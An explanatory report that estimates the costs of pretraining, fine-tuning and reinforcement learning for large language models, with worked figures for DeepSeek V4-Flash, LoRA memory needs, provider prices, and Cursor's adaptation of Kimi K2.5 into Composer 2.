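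When V3 and R1 drew worldwide attention in January 2025, many people took the figure for the full cost of a leading model. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, called that "wrong" and compared it to quoting one item on a parts list as the cost of the whole product. It estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, and put the capital cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them.

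Those sums are not the cost of V3 either. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created DeepSeek. The two firms used the chips for trading, research and serving customers as well as for training. Training V3 took 2,048 chips for less than two months, and the firms would have had the rest even if they had never trained it.

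Other sceptics suspected that DeepSeek had understated the chip time used in the run itself. Epoch AI found no evidence of this. The reported chip time fits the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, and if anything is high for a model of this design. Epoch AI also estimated that turning V3 into R1 added about $1 million of chip time. DeepSeek had not disclosed how many answers R1 generated during reinforcement learning, so Epoch AI inferred the number from the company's earlier work, and the true cost could easily be half or double the estimate.

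Most of the dispute was about how people had interpreted the number. *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, first said that the cited numbers "are not yet true", then added a note that DeepSeek itself had listed the costs those numbers excluded.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much the excluded research cost. Patel and colleagues report that a team spent several months developing a way to store earlier text in less memory, which DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model and used again in V3. They also estimate that the company has about 150 staff. Even at an assumed $100,000 each, the staff would cost $15 million a year, nearly three times the published figure for training V3.

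### Why followers can pay less

A company that knows which ideas work can skip many of the experiments needed to find them. It can learn some of these ideas from published work, such as DeepSeek's detailed description of V3's design and training procedure. Patel and colleagues expected Western developers to copy V3's improvements almost immediately. Better methods can save a lot of compute. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as V3 and scored significantly lower on standard tests, a difference that Epoch AI attributes to V3's better algorithms. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by three quarters each year. At that rate, a company that waits two years needs a sixteenth of the original compute to reach the same level.

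Another way to catch up is to train on a stronger model's outputs. This is a form of distillation, the technique DeepSeek used to merge its specialist models into V4-Flash. The training can be very cheap. To make the final version of R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3's base model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by an earlier version of R1. Epoch AI assumes about 8,000 tokens per example and two passes through the data, or 12.8 billion tokens in total. At V3's pretraining speed, that would take about 2,300 GPU-hours and cost around $4,600, so nearly all of the expense lay in producing a model that could write the examples.

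A company can also collect such examples from a competitor's model. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, MiniMax concentrated on coding and the use of software tools, and redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

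Thirteen million exchanges is about sixteen times the number of examples in R1's fine-tuning set, so the campaign could have supplied a great deal of training material. Anthropic says that distillation gives a competitor powerful capabilities at "a fraction of the cost" of independent development, but it did not publish a figure for the saving or measure publicly how much MiniMax's model improved. Anthropic also has a stake, since it competes with these companies and uses the episode to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. It acknowledges that distillation is legitimate in itself and that developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but it objects to the false accounts and the breach of its terms.

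If followers save on experiments, final runs should make up a larger share of their research spending than they do at a leading company. MiniMax's share was 22.6% and OpenAI's was 9.6%, which fits that prediction. Denain and Wu note that the difference also fits Anthropic's accusation. But the evidence is thin, because most of the difference disappears when the Hailuo models are left out. Anthropic also gives no dates for the campaign, so the model MiniMax was training then may not be among the 2025 releases counted in the 22.6%.

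Z.ai is also a follower, and its 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share. Denain and Wu mention that Andon Labs, an AI testing company, found that Z.ai's GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude. They give this little weight because GLM-5 could have learned to do this from AI-written text on the web.

The ratios also don't measure how much a developer saves by following others. OpenAI spent 35 times as much on research compute as MiniMax, but it was developing more capable models, and its research may have produced ideas that both companies later used. Measuring the saving would require comparing two developers with equally capable models, one of which was built without help from the other developer's methods or outputs.

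### Which figure to use

The cost of the final run, including post-training, is a measure of what it costs to repeat a known training method. Discovering the method costs more because it also involves experiments, abandoned models and staff. For a model like V4-Flash, the final run costs several million dollars, while total development may cost more than a hundred million. A team reproducing the model will usually pay something in between, because published descriptions omit details and the team still needs suitable data and the skill to carry out the method.

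The cost of the final training run is normally the right figure to compare with the cost of fine-tuning, because quoted fine-tuning costs also tend to cover one successful run and leave out failed attempts and wages. Comparing a $100 fine-tuning job with a developer's entire research budget would exaggerate the gap. A comparison that includes experiments and staff should include them for both training and fine-tuning.

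## Estimating the cost of a fine-tuning run

Fine-tuning V4-Flash for three passes over 10 million tokens of examples cost $180 at Together AI's prices in late November 2026. The arithmetic alone takes less than two GPU-hours, which rent for a few dollars. Much of the difference probably comes from memory, because the chips must hold all 284 billion parameters however short the job is. An estimate therefore has to include memory as well as arithmetic.

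### Memory and hardware

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. The procedure that turns errors into adjustments is called the optimizer, and the standard one, Adam, brings the memory needed to about 16 bytes per parameter. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) gives the usual breakdown, which comes from an earlier paper on a memory-saving method called ZeRO:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself, as a 16-bit number
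- 2 bytes for its gradient, the calculated effect of the weight on the error
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight, so that small adjustments don't vanish in rounding
- 8 bytes for two running averages, one of past gradients and one of their squares, which Adam uses to decide how far to move the weight

For V4-Flash this comes to 4.5 terabytes, which would fill 57 chips of 80 gigabytes each. *MegaTrain* (2026), a paper on training very large models with a single chip, gives a lower minimum of 12 bytes per parameter because it leaves out the precise copy. DeepSeek's optimizer, Muon, keeps one running average where Adam keeps two, so it would also need about 12 bytes, or 3.4 terabytes for V4-Flash.

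Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results that the software saves in the forward pass and uses in the backward pass. According to *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (2026), their size grows with the number of layers, the width of the model, the length of each text and the number of texts in a batch. They can take up more memory than everything else. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026) describes a run that adjusted all 32.8 billion parameters of Qwen3-32B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The 16-byte rule gave 525 gigabytes, or 32.8 on each of 16 chips, but the measured use was 82 gigabytes per chip, two and a half times as much. Recomputing activations, as DeepSeek did in pretraining, would have lowered that figure.

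A person with few chips can keep most of this data in the host computer's ordinary memory and move it to the chip in pieces. *MegaTrain* covers models with more than 100 billion parameters. Training one takes at least 1.2 terabytes of memory, far more than any single chip has, so most of the data has to be stored off the chip.

Adjusting fewer weights takes less memory, because a weight that stays fixed needs no gradient, precise copy or running averages. It takes only 2 bytes, or half a byte when compressed to 4 bits. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, lists Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters, at 62 gigabytes in 16-bit form, 34 in 8-bit and 18 in 4-bit. The 4-bit version is slightly larger than half a byte per parameter would suggest. V4-Flash would need 568 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter and at least 142 at half a byte.

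### How LoRA works

LoRA, the method that most fine-tuning services use, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by an AI company that sells fine-tuning, writes it as:

**W′ = W + γBA**

W is one of the model's original grids of weights, B and A are two much thinner grids, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. Multiplying B by A gives a grid of the same shape as W, which the software scales by γ and adds to W. Training changes only B and A. B starts filled with zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

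Suppose W is 4,096 by 4,096, so it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, B is 4,096 by 32 and A is 32 by 4,096. Together they contain 262,144 numbers, one sixty-fourth as many as W. The user chooses the rank, which limits how complicated the correction can be.

In a mixture-of-experts model, every expert needs its own pair of thin grids of numbers, so the total to train can be large. Thinking Machines reduced the total by dividing the rank by the number of experts that process each token. V4-Flash sends each token to six routed experts, so a rank of 32 becomes about 5 per expert. The correction, known as an adapter, then has about 1 billion trainable numbers in the experts, or 0.36% of the model. Training them takes about 16 gigabytes of memory, at 16 bytes each. With the full rank of 32 in every expert, the adapter would have 6.5 billion numbers and need about 104 gigabytes.

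| Method | Memory for V4-Flash, without activations | Fewest 80-gigabyte chips |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning with Adam | 4,544 GB | 57 |
| Full fine-tuning with Muon | 3,408 GB | 43 |
| LoRA, original weights in 16 bits | 584 GB | 8 |
| LoRA, original weights in 8 bits | 300 GB | 4 |
| LoRA, original weights in 4 bits | 158 GB | 2 |

Real jobs need more chips than the table shows, because LoRA does little to shrink the activations. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025) explains that the software still stores activations for the whole model, since the error must pass back through the fixed layers to reach the trainable numbers. The two chips in the last row would have almost no memory left. A B300, a newer NVIDIA chip with 275 gigabytes, could hold the 4-bit model and its adapter with more than 100 gigabytes to spare. Together AI rents one for $11.49 an hour on demand. If the training software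 supports V4-Flash in 4-bit form, a single rented B300 is enough to modify it.

LoRA reduces arithmetic less than it reduces memory use. Pretraining takes six operations per active parameter per token, two of which calculate the adjustment to each weight. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so the software skips those two, but it still has to carry the error back through the weights. That leaves four operations, plus a little work on the matrices B and A.

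Thinking Machines calculates that full fine-tuning of an N by N grid takes exactly 3N² multiply-and-add pairs per token, while LoRA with an adapter of rank R takes 2N² + 6NR. For the grid above, LoRA needs 68% as many operations as full fine-tuning. Like the pretraining formula, these counts leave out attention.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines tested whether a model learns less when training changes so few numbers. It trained several Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with full fine-tuning and with adapters of rank 1 to 512, using one public data set of instructions and another of worked reasoning, and measured how well each model learned to predict the text. For every setting, it tried a range of learning rates, which control the size of each adjustment, and kept the best.

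High-rank adapters learned at almost the same pace as full fine-tuning. Low-rank ones kept up at first, then slowed as they ran out of capacity. Large batches hurt LoRA's performance more than full fine-tuning's, and raising the rank did not help. Both methods did best with small batches, though, so the difference may rarely matter in practice.

LoRA also did worse when the researchers applied it only to the attention layers, as the original LoRA paper had recommended. An adapter with 250 million parameters in those layers learned less than one with 240 million in the layers that hold most of the model's weights, which in a mixture-of-experts model are the experts. Some of LoRA's earlier reputation for weakness may come from people putting adapters only in the attention layers.

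A rough calculation shows how much data it would take to fill an adapter. Thinking Machines cite earlier research that a network can store about 2 bits of information per parameter, and estimate that a typical data set contains about 1 bit per token. The V4-Flash adapter could then store about 2 billion bits, which is 200 times the information in 10 million tokens of examples, and would fill up only at around 2 billion tokens. This is only a guide, because 2 bits per parameter is what a network can store after very long training, and learning may slow down well before that limit. On the other hand, a model does not have to memorize its examples to learn from them.

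Reinforcement learning needs even less capacity, because the model gets only a score to learn from on each attempt. In one experiment on mathematics, about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplied at most 320,000 bits of information. The smallest adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a rank-1 adapter, has 3 million parameters, and it performed as well as full fine-tuning.

LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning when the data resemble pretraining. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 prompt-response pairs and, separately, about 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining. At the usual low ranks, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning, but the model also forgot less of what it could do before. Twenty billion tokens is about ten times what the V4-Flash adapter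 could store, so a company that wants to teach the model that much new knowledge should budget for full fine-tuning and the dozens of chips it requires.

Thinking Machines have a commercial interest in these findings, since their fine-tuning service offers only LoRA. But their account is detailed enough for others to check, and Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* explains how to reproduce the results with its own free software.

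### The price of tuning V4-Flash

A data set of ten million tokens, or 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, is fairly generous for a narrow purpose. Together AI charges $6 per million tokens for supervised fine-tuning of V4-Flash and bills for every pass through the data, so three passes, or 30 million tokens, cost $180.

The model on the price list is the version from July 31. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning the same 284-billion-parameter design again, and an optional module that speeds up text generation accounts for the larger count of 304 billion. The estimate therefore applies to either release. With the same assumptions about chips as for pretraining, the calculation is:

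1. Four operations × 13 billion active parameters × 30 million tokens is about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.
2. A chip that performs 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP an hour takes 1.75 hours.
3. At $2 an hour, that costs $3.50. At Together AI's on-demand price of $3.99 for an H100, it costs $7.

The list price of $180 is 26 to 51 times this estimate. For that amount, a customer could rent eight H100s from Together AI for more than five and a half hours, but the arithmetic would take those GPUs 13 minutes.

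Part of the difference is the provider's margin and the cost of chips that sit idle between jobs. Huynh (2026) estimates in *Tinker Model Pricing* that tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a rented A100, an older NVIDIA chip, costs about $0.09 per million tokens. Thinking Machines charged $0.40 at the time. Huynh works for Beam, which rents out chips and competes with Thinking Machines. The estimate is somewhat optimistic because it assumes 14 million tokens an hour, or about 40% of the chip's peak speed. At 25%, the cost would be about $0.15. For a small model, then, the service seems to charge roughly three to four times the cost of the chip time.

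Those factors alone would not explain a markup of 26 or more. V4-Flash needs only 1.6 times as many operations per token as an 8-billion-parameter dense model, but Together AI charges nearly 18 times as much for it. Its total size is a better explanation. The provider has to set aside chips, load hundreds of gigabytes of weights, and keep the chips synchronized throughout the job. *Democratizing LLM Efficiency* (Huang, 2026), a paper on making language models practical for smaller organizations, describes a similar problem with running mixtures of experts on a small scale. All the experts occupy memory while most sit idle, and the work of routing tokens can cancel out the savings in arithmetic.

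Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) recorded the same pattern in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, where they fine-tuned two Qwen models on the same data, using their own chips. One was a dense model with 4 billion parameters, and the other was a mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. The mixture of experts needs fewer operations per token, yet it took about eight GPU-hours for each field they studied, compared with one for the dense model. The two models' training settings differed somewhat, so size may not explain the whole difference.

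### Prices for other models

The same job on other models costs from about $10 to more than $1,000. The table gives Together AI's price per million tokens for each model, along with the price from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* if that company also lists the model.

| Model | Parameters (active) | Together AI | Thinking Machines | 30 million tokens at Together AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion (all) | $0.34 | – | $10 |
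| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion (all) | $2.03 | – | $61 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 117 billion (5 billion) | $2.50 | $0.74 | $75 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 397 billion (17 billion) | $5.60 | $6.60 | $168 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion (13 billion) | $6.00 | – | $180 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | $15.00 | $4.84 | $450 |

GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, is the most expensive model on Together AI's list, at $40 per million tokens, or $1,200 for this job. Larger models don't always cost more. Qwen3.5 397B is larger than V4-Flash by either measure but costs slightly less to fine-tune.

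Prices also differ between providers, by a factor of three for Kimi K2.6. Part of that difference may reflect the maximum sequence length. Thinking Machines charge $4.84 for sequences of up to 32,000 tokens but $15.40 for up to 128,000, which is close to Together AI's price. They don't offer tuning of V4-Flash, but they do offer it for their own Inkling-Small, which is nearly the same size, with 276 billion parameters and 12 billion active. At $1.73 per million tokens, the example job would cost $52 on that model. According to Huynh, Thinking Machines keep one copy of a model's original weights in memory and train many customers' adapters on it, so customers share the cost of the memory. This suggests that a provider could offer the job for much less than $180.

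Together AI appears to charge only about 10% more for full fine-tuning than for LoRA, but it offers full fine-tuning for fewer models. The largest is Llama 3.3 70B. V4-Flash is not included, so anyone who wants to adjust all of its weights has to rent the chips and run the job themselves.

Some billing rules can change the total a great deal. Together AI sets a minimum charge for each job, which is $4 for most small models, $12 for V4-Flash and $60 for Kimi K2.6. The V4-Flash minimum covers up to 2 million tokens, enough for three passes over about 650 examples of 1,000 tokens each. Together AI's *Fine-tuning pricing* also warns about turning off "packing," which joins short examples together to fill the model's input. Without packing, the company bills each example as if it had the maximum length. With a maximum of 8,000 tokens, the $180 job would cost $1,440.

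### The gap between pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining V4-Flash cost about $5.6 million, so the ratio to a $180 fine-tuning job is about 31,000 to 1. In FLOP, it is 1.6 million to 1. The model's size cancels out of the second ratio, because both calculations multiply by the same 13 billion active parameters:

**FLOP ratio = (6 × pretraining tokens) ÷ (4 × fine-tuning tokens)**

For a given method, the ratio therefore depends only on how many tokens each stage processes. For V4-Flash, training processes 32 trillion tokens and fine-tuning processes 30 million. With full fine-tuning, which also takes six operations, the ratio falls to about 1.1 million.

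The dollar ratio is about fifty times smaller than the FLOP ratio because it compares two different kinds of price. The $5.6 million is the rent for chips that a developer keeps busy for weeks, while the $180 is a retail price that includes idle time, memory and profit. At the retail rate of $6 per million tokens, processing V4-Flash's 32 trillion pretraining tokens would cost $192 million. The $5.6 million and the $180 are still fair estimates of what each buyer would pay, so the dollar ratio is the better guide to who can afford each run. The FLOP ratio matters more for laws that set compute thresholds.

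Both ratios shrink as the fine-tuning data grow:

| Tokens processed in fine-tuning | Price at $6 per million | Dollar ratio | FLOP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $12 | 470,000 to 1 | 24 million to 1 |
| 30 million | $180 | 31,000 to 1 | 1.6 million to 1 |
| 300 million | $1,800 | 3,100 to 1 | 160,000 to 1 |
| 3 billion | $18,000 | 310 to 1 | 16,000 to 1 |
| 12.8 billion | $76,800 | 73 to 1 | 3,800 to 1 |

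The last row is the amount of text that Epoch AI assumed DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. On rented chips, the same LoRA job would take about 750 GPU-hours and cost $1,500 at $2 an hour, compared with the retail price of $76,800, if the user could keep the chips as busy as in pretraining. Retail prices make sense for small jobs, but a customer with billions of tokens would do better to rent hardware. The table covers only supervised fine-tuning. Large reinforcement learning runs can cost far more, because the model has to generate much of the text it learns from.

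The ratio of pretraining cost to fine-tuning cost can depend as much on accounting choices as on the data. If pretraining cost $3 million to $14 million, the ratio is between 17,000 and 78,000 to 1. Someone who wanted to exaggerate the gap could divide the roughly $100 million that V4's whole development may have cost by the $3.50 of raw chip time, and get nearly 30 million to 1.

### Research budgets as a check

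Researchers' accounts of their own projects are a useful check on vendors' price lists. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of each stage of training for a 4-billion-parameter model from EvoLM, a set of models other researchers built to study training. It assumes an A100 at $1.50 an hour and 40% utilization, and puts the cost of pretraining on 320 billion tokens at about $26,000.

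They estimated the cost of the data for fine-tuning but not the cost of the computing. By their estimate, a stronger model could write 500,000 mathematics problems with solutions for about $100, but their formula counts only some of the tokens in each example. Each example has about 250 tokens, so the full set has 125 million, which would cost about $300 at the price they quote of $2.40 per million. The computing would cost less, at about $10 for one pass through the set at their rate for pretraining.

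The ratio of pretraining to fine-tuning compute is then about 2,600 to 1, far below the figure for V4-Flash, because the EvoLM model was pretrained on a hundredth as much text and fine-tuned on a larger dataset. Pretraining a small model is so cheap that including the cost of data lowers the ratio to between about 85 and 240 to 1.

Gong, Li and Zhou reported what they spent on fine-tuning models to predict the prestige of the journal that would publish a given research idea. They tuned three models for each of eight social sciences, 24 in all, using between about 2,100 and 5,600 examples per field. The eight versions of GPT-4.1-nano, a small closed model, cost about $10 each through OpenAI's service, or $80 in total. The 16 Qwen models took about 72 hours on A100s, which would cost $108 at $1.50 an hour. The average for the 24 models is less than $8. Tuning the larger GPT-4.1 once cost another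 $200.

These budgets support the estimate for V4-Flash. Both projects used much smaller open models, but they budgeted around $10 of computing for a useful fine-tuning run, about the same as Together AI's price for an 8-billion-parameter model. The price of tuning GPT-4.1 shows how much more a provider may charge for a large model that only it can offer.

### Costs beyond computing

Computing is often the smallest cost of a fine-tuning project, which also involves obtaining the examples, choosing the settings, checking the result and keeping the finished model running.

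**Data.** Examples written by another model are cheap. At Together AI's prices, 10 million tokens of output cost $12 from DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and $150 from Kimi K3, a stronger model. Human work costs much more. Writing 10,000 examples by hand at ten minutes each would take almost 1,700 hours and cost about $33,000 at $20 an hour. Existing records can be cheap, as they were for Gong and colleagues, who took their examples from published articles. Even so, specialists had to sort the journals into four levels of prestige, and consulted further experts about difficult cases.

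The first run often produces a disappointing model, and further attempts add to the cost. Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best with a learning rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning uses, so someone who copies settings from one method to the other may waste several runs. Together AI refunds jobs that crash, but not those that produce a poor model. Ten attempts at the V4-Flash job would cost $1,800. Repeated runs on a small model cost little. Huynh cites a published tutorial in which tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 7,244 examples used about $25 of credit, including the failed runs, though this is only one anecdote.

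Failures cost more in full fine-tuning, because the customer pays for the chips even when they are idle. The 16 B300s in the Qwen3-32B run would cost $184 an hour at Together AI's on-demand price, so an hour spent looking for a fault would cost more than the entire V4-Flash job.

At the $330,000 a year that Cottier and colleagues assumed for staff at leading developers, a day of an engineer's time costs about $1,270, seven times the price of the tuning. Most people who fine-tune models earn much less, but even at $100,000 a year, a day of their time costs more than twice as much as the tuning. Huang argues that researchers should count this expertise when they compare methods, because most hospitals and small companies can't use a method that saves computing but requires specialists. Huang calls this "Overhead-Aware Efficiency," but does not put a price on expertise and regards measuring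 it as an open problem.

A project with ten runs and two weeks of a highly paid engineer's time would cost about $14,500. V4-Flash's pretraining run cost 390 times as much. Developing the V4 models may have cost around a hundred million dollars, or about 7,000 times as much as the fine-tuning project. This second comparison is fairer because both figures include failed attempts. The ratio would be somewhat larger if the estimate for DeepSeek included salaries, as the fine-tuning figure does.

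**Evaluation.** Checking whether a tuned model works can cost more than tuning it. Gong and colleagues compared their models with 48 journal editors and board members and 174 junior researchers, who supplied 2,914 ratings. The team offered participants 100 yuan, access to a research tool, or both. If everyone had taken the money, the payments would have totaled about $3,100, eight times what the team spent on tuning, including GPT-4.1. This evaluation was unusually thorough because the researchers wanted to publish a comparison with human experts. A company would need similar care before relying on a tuned model in medicine or law.

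Fine-tuning a model for a specialized purpose can weaken its safety training, and Huang describes the extra training needed to restore it as costly. Irresponsible modification is therefore cheaper, because a modifier who doesn't care whether the model is reliable or safe can skip both testing and this extra training.

**Running the model.** A tuned version of V4-Flash needs as much memory to run as the original. The adapter is only about 2 gigabytes in 16-bit form and is easy to copy. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide for researchers at Stanford University, recommends tuning a model at Together AI, then downloading the adapter and running it on the university's own computers. Users without such computers have to rent them. Together AI charges $11.49 an hour for a B300 GPU reserved for one customer's model. If V4-Flash runs on one B300, hosting costs more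 than the $180 tuning job after 16 hours and comes to about $8,400 a month.

Sharing hardware can make hosting much cheaper, since one server can keep a single copy of the original weights in memory and apply a different adapter for each customer. Not every model that customers can tune is available for shared hosting, and Together AI's *Supported models* advises them to check before they start training. A person who needs the model only for an afternoon can instead rent a chip for a few hours.

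## When adapting a model costs more than training it did

The $180 job on V4-Flash is near the cheap end of what people call fine-tuning. At the expensive end, a company may train a released model with more compute than the original developer used. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, did this in 2026 with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Cursor says its own training accounted for about three quarters of the compute in the resulting model, Composer 2. Adaptation on this scale usually includes reinforcement learning, which costs much more than training on existing examples.

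### Why reinforcement learning costs more

In supervised fine-tuning, the software processes all the tokens of an example at once, and each token in the response supplies a correction. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to generate its own attempts, one token at a time, and the software can adjust the weights only after those attempts are scored.

The extra arithmetic per token is modest. For DeepSeek's R1, Epoch AI counted about eight operations per active parameter, compared with six in pretraining. The number of tokens needed for each adjustment matters more. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions per training step. Each of these 512 answers received one score and could be up to 32,768 tokens long, so one step could take nearly 17 million tokens, more than the whole data set in the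 $180 example.

The model learns nothing from some of those scores. DeepSeek's method compares the model's answers to the same question, so if all of them are right or all are wrong, there is no better answer to reinforce. Long tasks make the problem worse. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes coding attempts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and end in a single score. If the model makes hundreds of valid tool calls and one call to a tool that doesn't exist, the mistake barely affects the score.

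Chips also do less useful work per hour at this stage. To generate each token, a chip has to read weights from memory, but it does relatively little arithmetic with them, whereas in pretraining it uses the same weights for thousands of tokens at once. Attempts finish at different times too, which can leave chips idle.

Denain and Wu assume lower utilization for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, but the range in their main text differs from the one in their appendix, and they don't explain why. The table shows what 10²⁴ FLOP would cost on H800s at $2 an hour under each assumption.

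| Stage | Assumed utilization | Cost of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15–35% | $1.6 million to $3.7 million |
| Reinforcement learning, main text | 5–20% | $2.8 million to $11 million |
| Reinforcement learning, appendix | 1–10% | $5.6 million to $56 million |

The two utilization ranges for reinforcement learning overlap between 5% and 10%. At those rates, the same amount of computation costs 2.5 to 5 times as much as at the 25% assumed for V4-Flash's pretraining.

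### Reinforcement learning on small models

An individual can still afford a short run on a small model. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) reports five runs that trained models of 1.7 billion or 4 billion parameters to write summaries for a second, fixed model. Each run took 8 to 18 H100-hours, including scoring, and would cost $32 to $72 at Together AI's on-demand price.

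*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compares the costs of published projects that used reinforcement learning to improve small models at mathematics. The cheapest cost $42, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the most expensive cost $103,000, for a model with 32 billion. The method used in the $103,000 run cost $1,200 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and $6,300 on a 7-billion-parameter model. Some of these figures are approximate because Akgül and colleagues worked them out from training scripts.

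They also argue that most of this spending is unnecessary. They compared four models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models, token by token. Each pair differed at only about 1–4% of positions, where the trained model's top choice was almost always among the base model's five most likely tokens. Changing only the tokens at those positions in the base model's output reproduced the trained model's accuracy, while random changes did not help.

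Akgül and colleagues then tried to get the same improvement without reinforcement learning. They had the base model write 20 answers to each of 150 problems, kept the 50 that it got right only some of the time, and trained a LoRA adapter at the points where the model was most uncertain. This cost between $4 and $25 per model. The adapted 32-billion-parameter model averaged 44.0% across six mathematics tests, compared with 43.6% for the $103,000 run. The adapted 7-billion-parameter model fell slightly short of the $6,300 run.

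These results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining, and that cheaper methods can sometimes do the same. But the results come from fairly small models and from mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Cursor's experience with longer coding tasks suggests otherwise.

### What DeepSeek-R1 added to V3

DeepSeek estimated that training V3 into R1 cost $294,000, assuming H800 GPUs rent for $2 an hour. Of this, $202,000 went to R1-Zero, a preliminary model that DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model. Another $10,000 went to creating fine-tuning examples, and $82,000 to training R1 itself.

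The total is consistent with the hardware DeepSeek describes. DeepSeek used 512 chips for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and 80 hours on R1, or roughly 142,000 GPU-hours, and creating the examples took another 5,000. The paper also calls the 80 hours "about 4 days", but four full days would add only about $16,000 to the total. Nearly all the time for R1 must have gone to reinforcement learning, since the supervised stage probably needed only around 2,300 GPU-hours.

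The $294,000 covers chip time for someone who already has V3. It comes on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. It also excludes salaries and DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model. R1's added training cost about 5% of DeepSeek's published figure for V3.

Epoch AI's earlier estimate of about $1 million was more than three times too high. Epoch AI had assumed about 65,000 answers per training step. If R1-Zero used 512 per step, as the 32-billion-parameter model did, and Epoch AI's other assumptions hold, the useful arithmetic came to about 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. The chips could have done 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP in that time at their 16-bit peak, so their utilization would have been about 1.3%. Epoch AI had considered even 5% unrealistically low, but this rough calculation supports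 the lower range in Denain and Wu's appendix.

The improvement was large relative to its cost. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 39.2% for V3. On the programming-contest site Codeforces, R1's rating was 2,029, compared with 1,134 for V3. On a test of practical software engineering, the score rose only from 42.0% to 49.2%, and DeepSeek noted that it had used very little reinforcement learning data for such work. Cursor set out to improve performance on this kind of work.

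### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor launched Composer 2 on March 19, 2026, without mentioning Kimi. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), users spotted references to the base model and pressed the company to explain. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, replied that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base. Moonshot said in a statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced, that Cursor had used the model under a commercial partnership.

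Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor chose it after testing candidate models on their programming knowledge and on how well they predicted the company's own code and tracked a program's state. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two main stages of further training.

The first stage was continued pretraining, in which the model kept learning to predict text, mostly code. Cursor spent most of this stage's compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then trained more briefly on sequences of 256,000, and finished with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. To test whether continued pretraining helped later, Cursor trained three versions of a smaller Qwen model with different amounts of it, then gave each the same reinforcement learning. The versions that had learned to predict code better scored higher after reinforcement learning.

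In the second stage, the model attempted coding tasks in copies of the environment that Cursor's customers use. Cursor rewarded correct and concise code, and penalized attempts that took more effort than the task needed. A partner company, Fireworks AI, generated the attempts on chips in the United States and Europe while a separate cluster adjusted the weights, so neither had to wait for the other. After every step, the cluster sent out the weight changes, which took up only a few gigabytes.

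Cursor adjusted all the weights at this stage. By the rule of 16 bytes per parameter, that takes 16.6 terabytes of memory, or 61 B300 chips, before counting activations. Each attempt also needed its own virtual computer for editing and running code. Cursor built a system that could run hundreds of thousands of these virtual computers in each cluster. They run on ordinary processors, and a FLOP count does not include the cost of those processors.

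| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | – | 61.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% |

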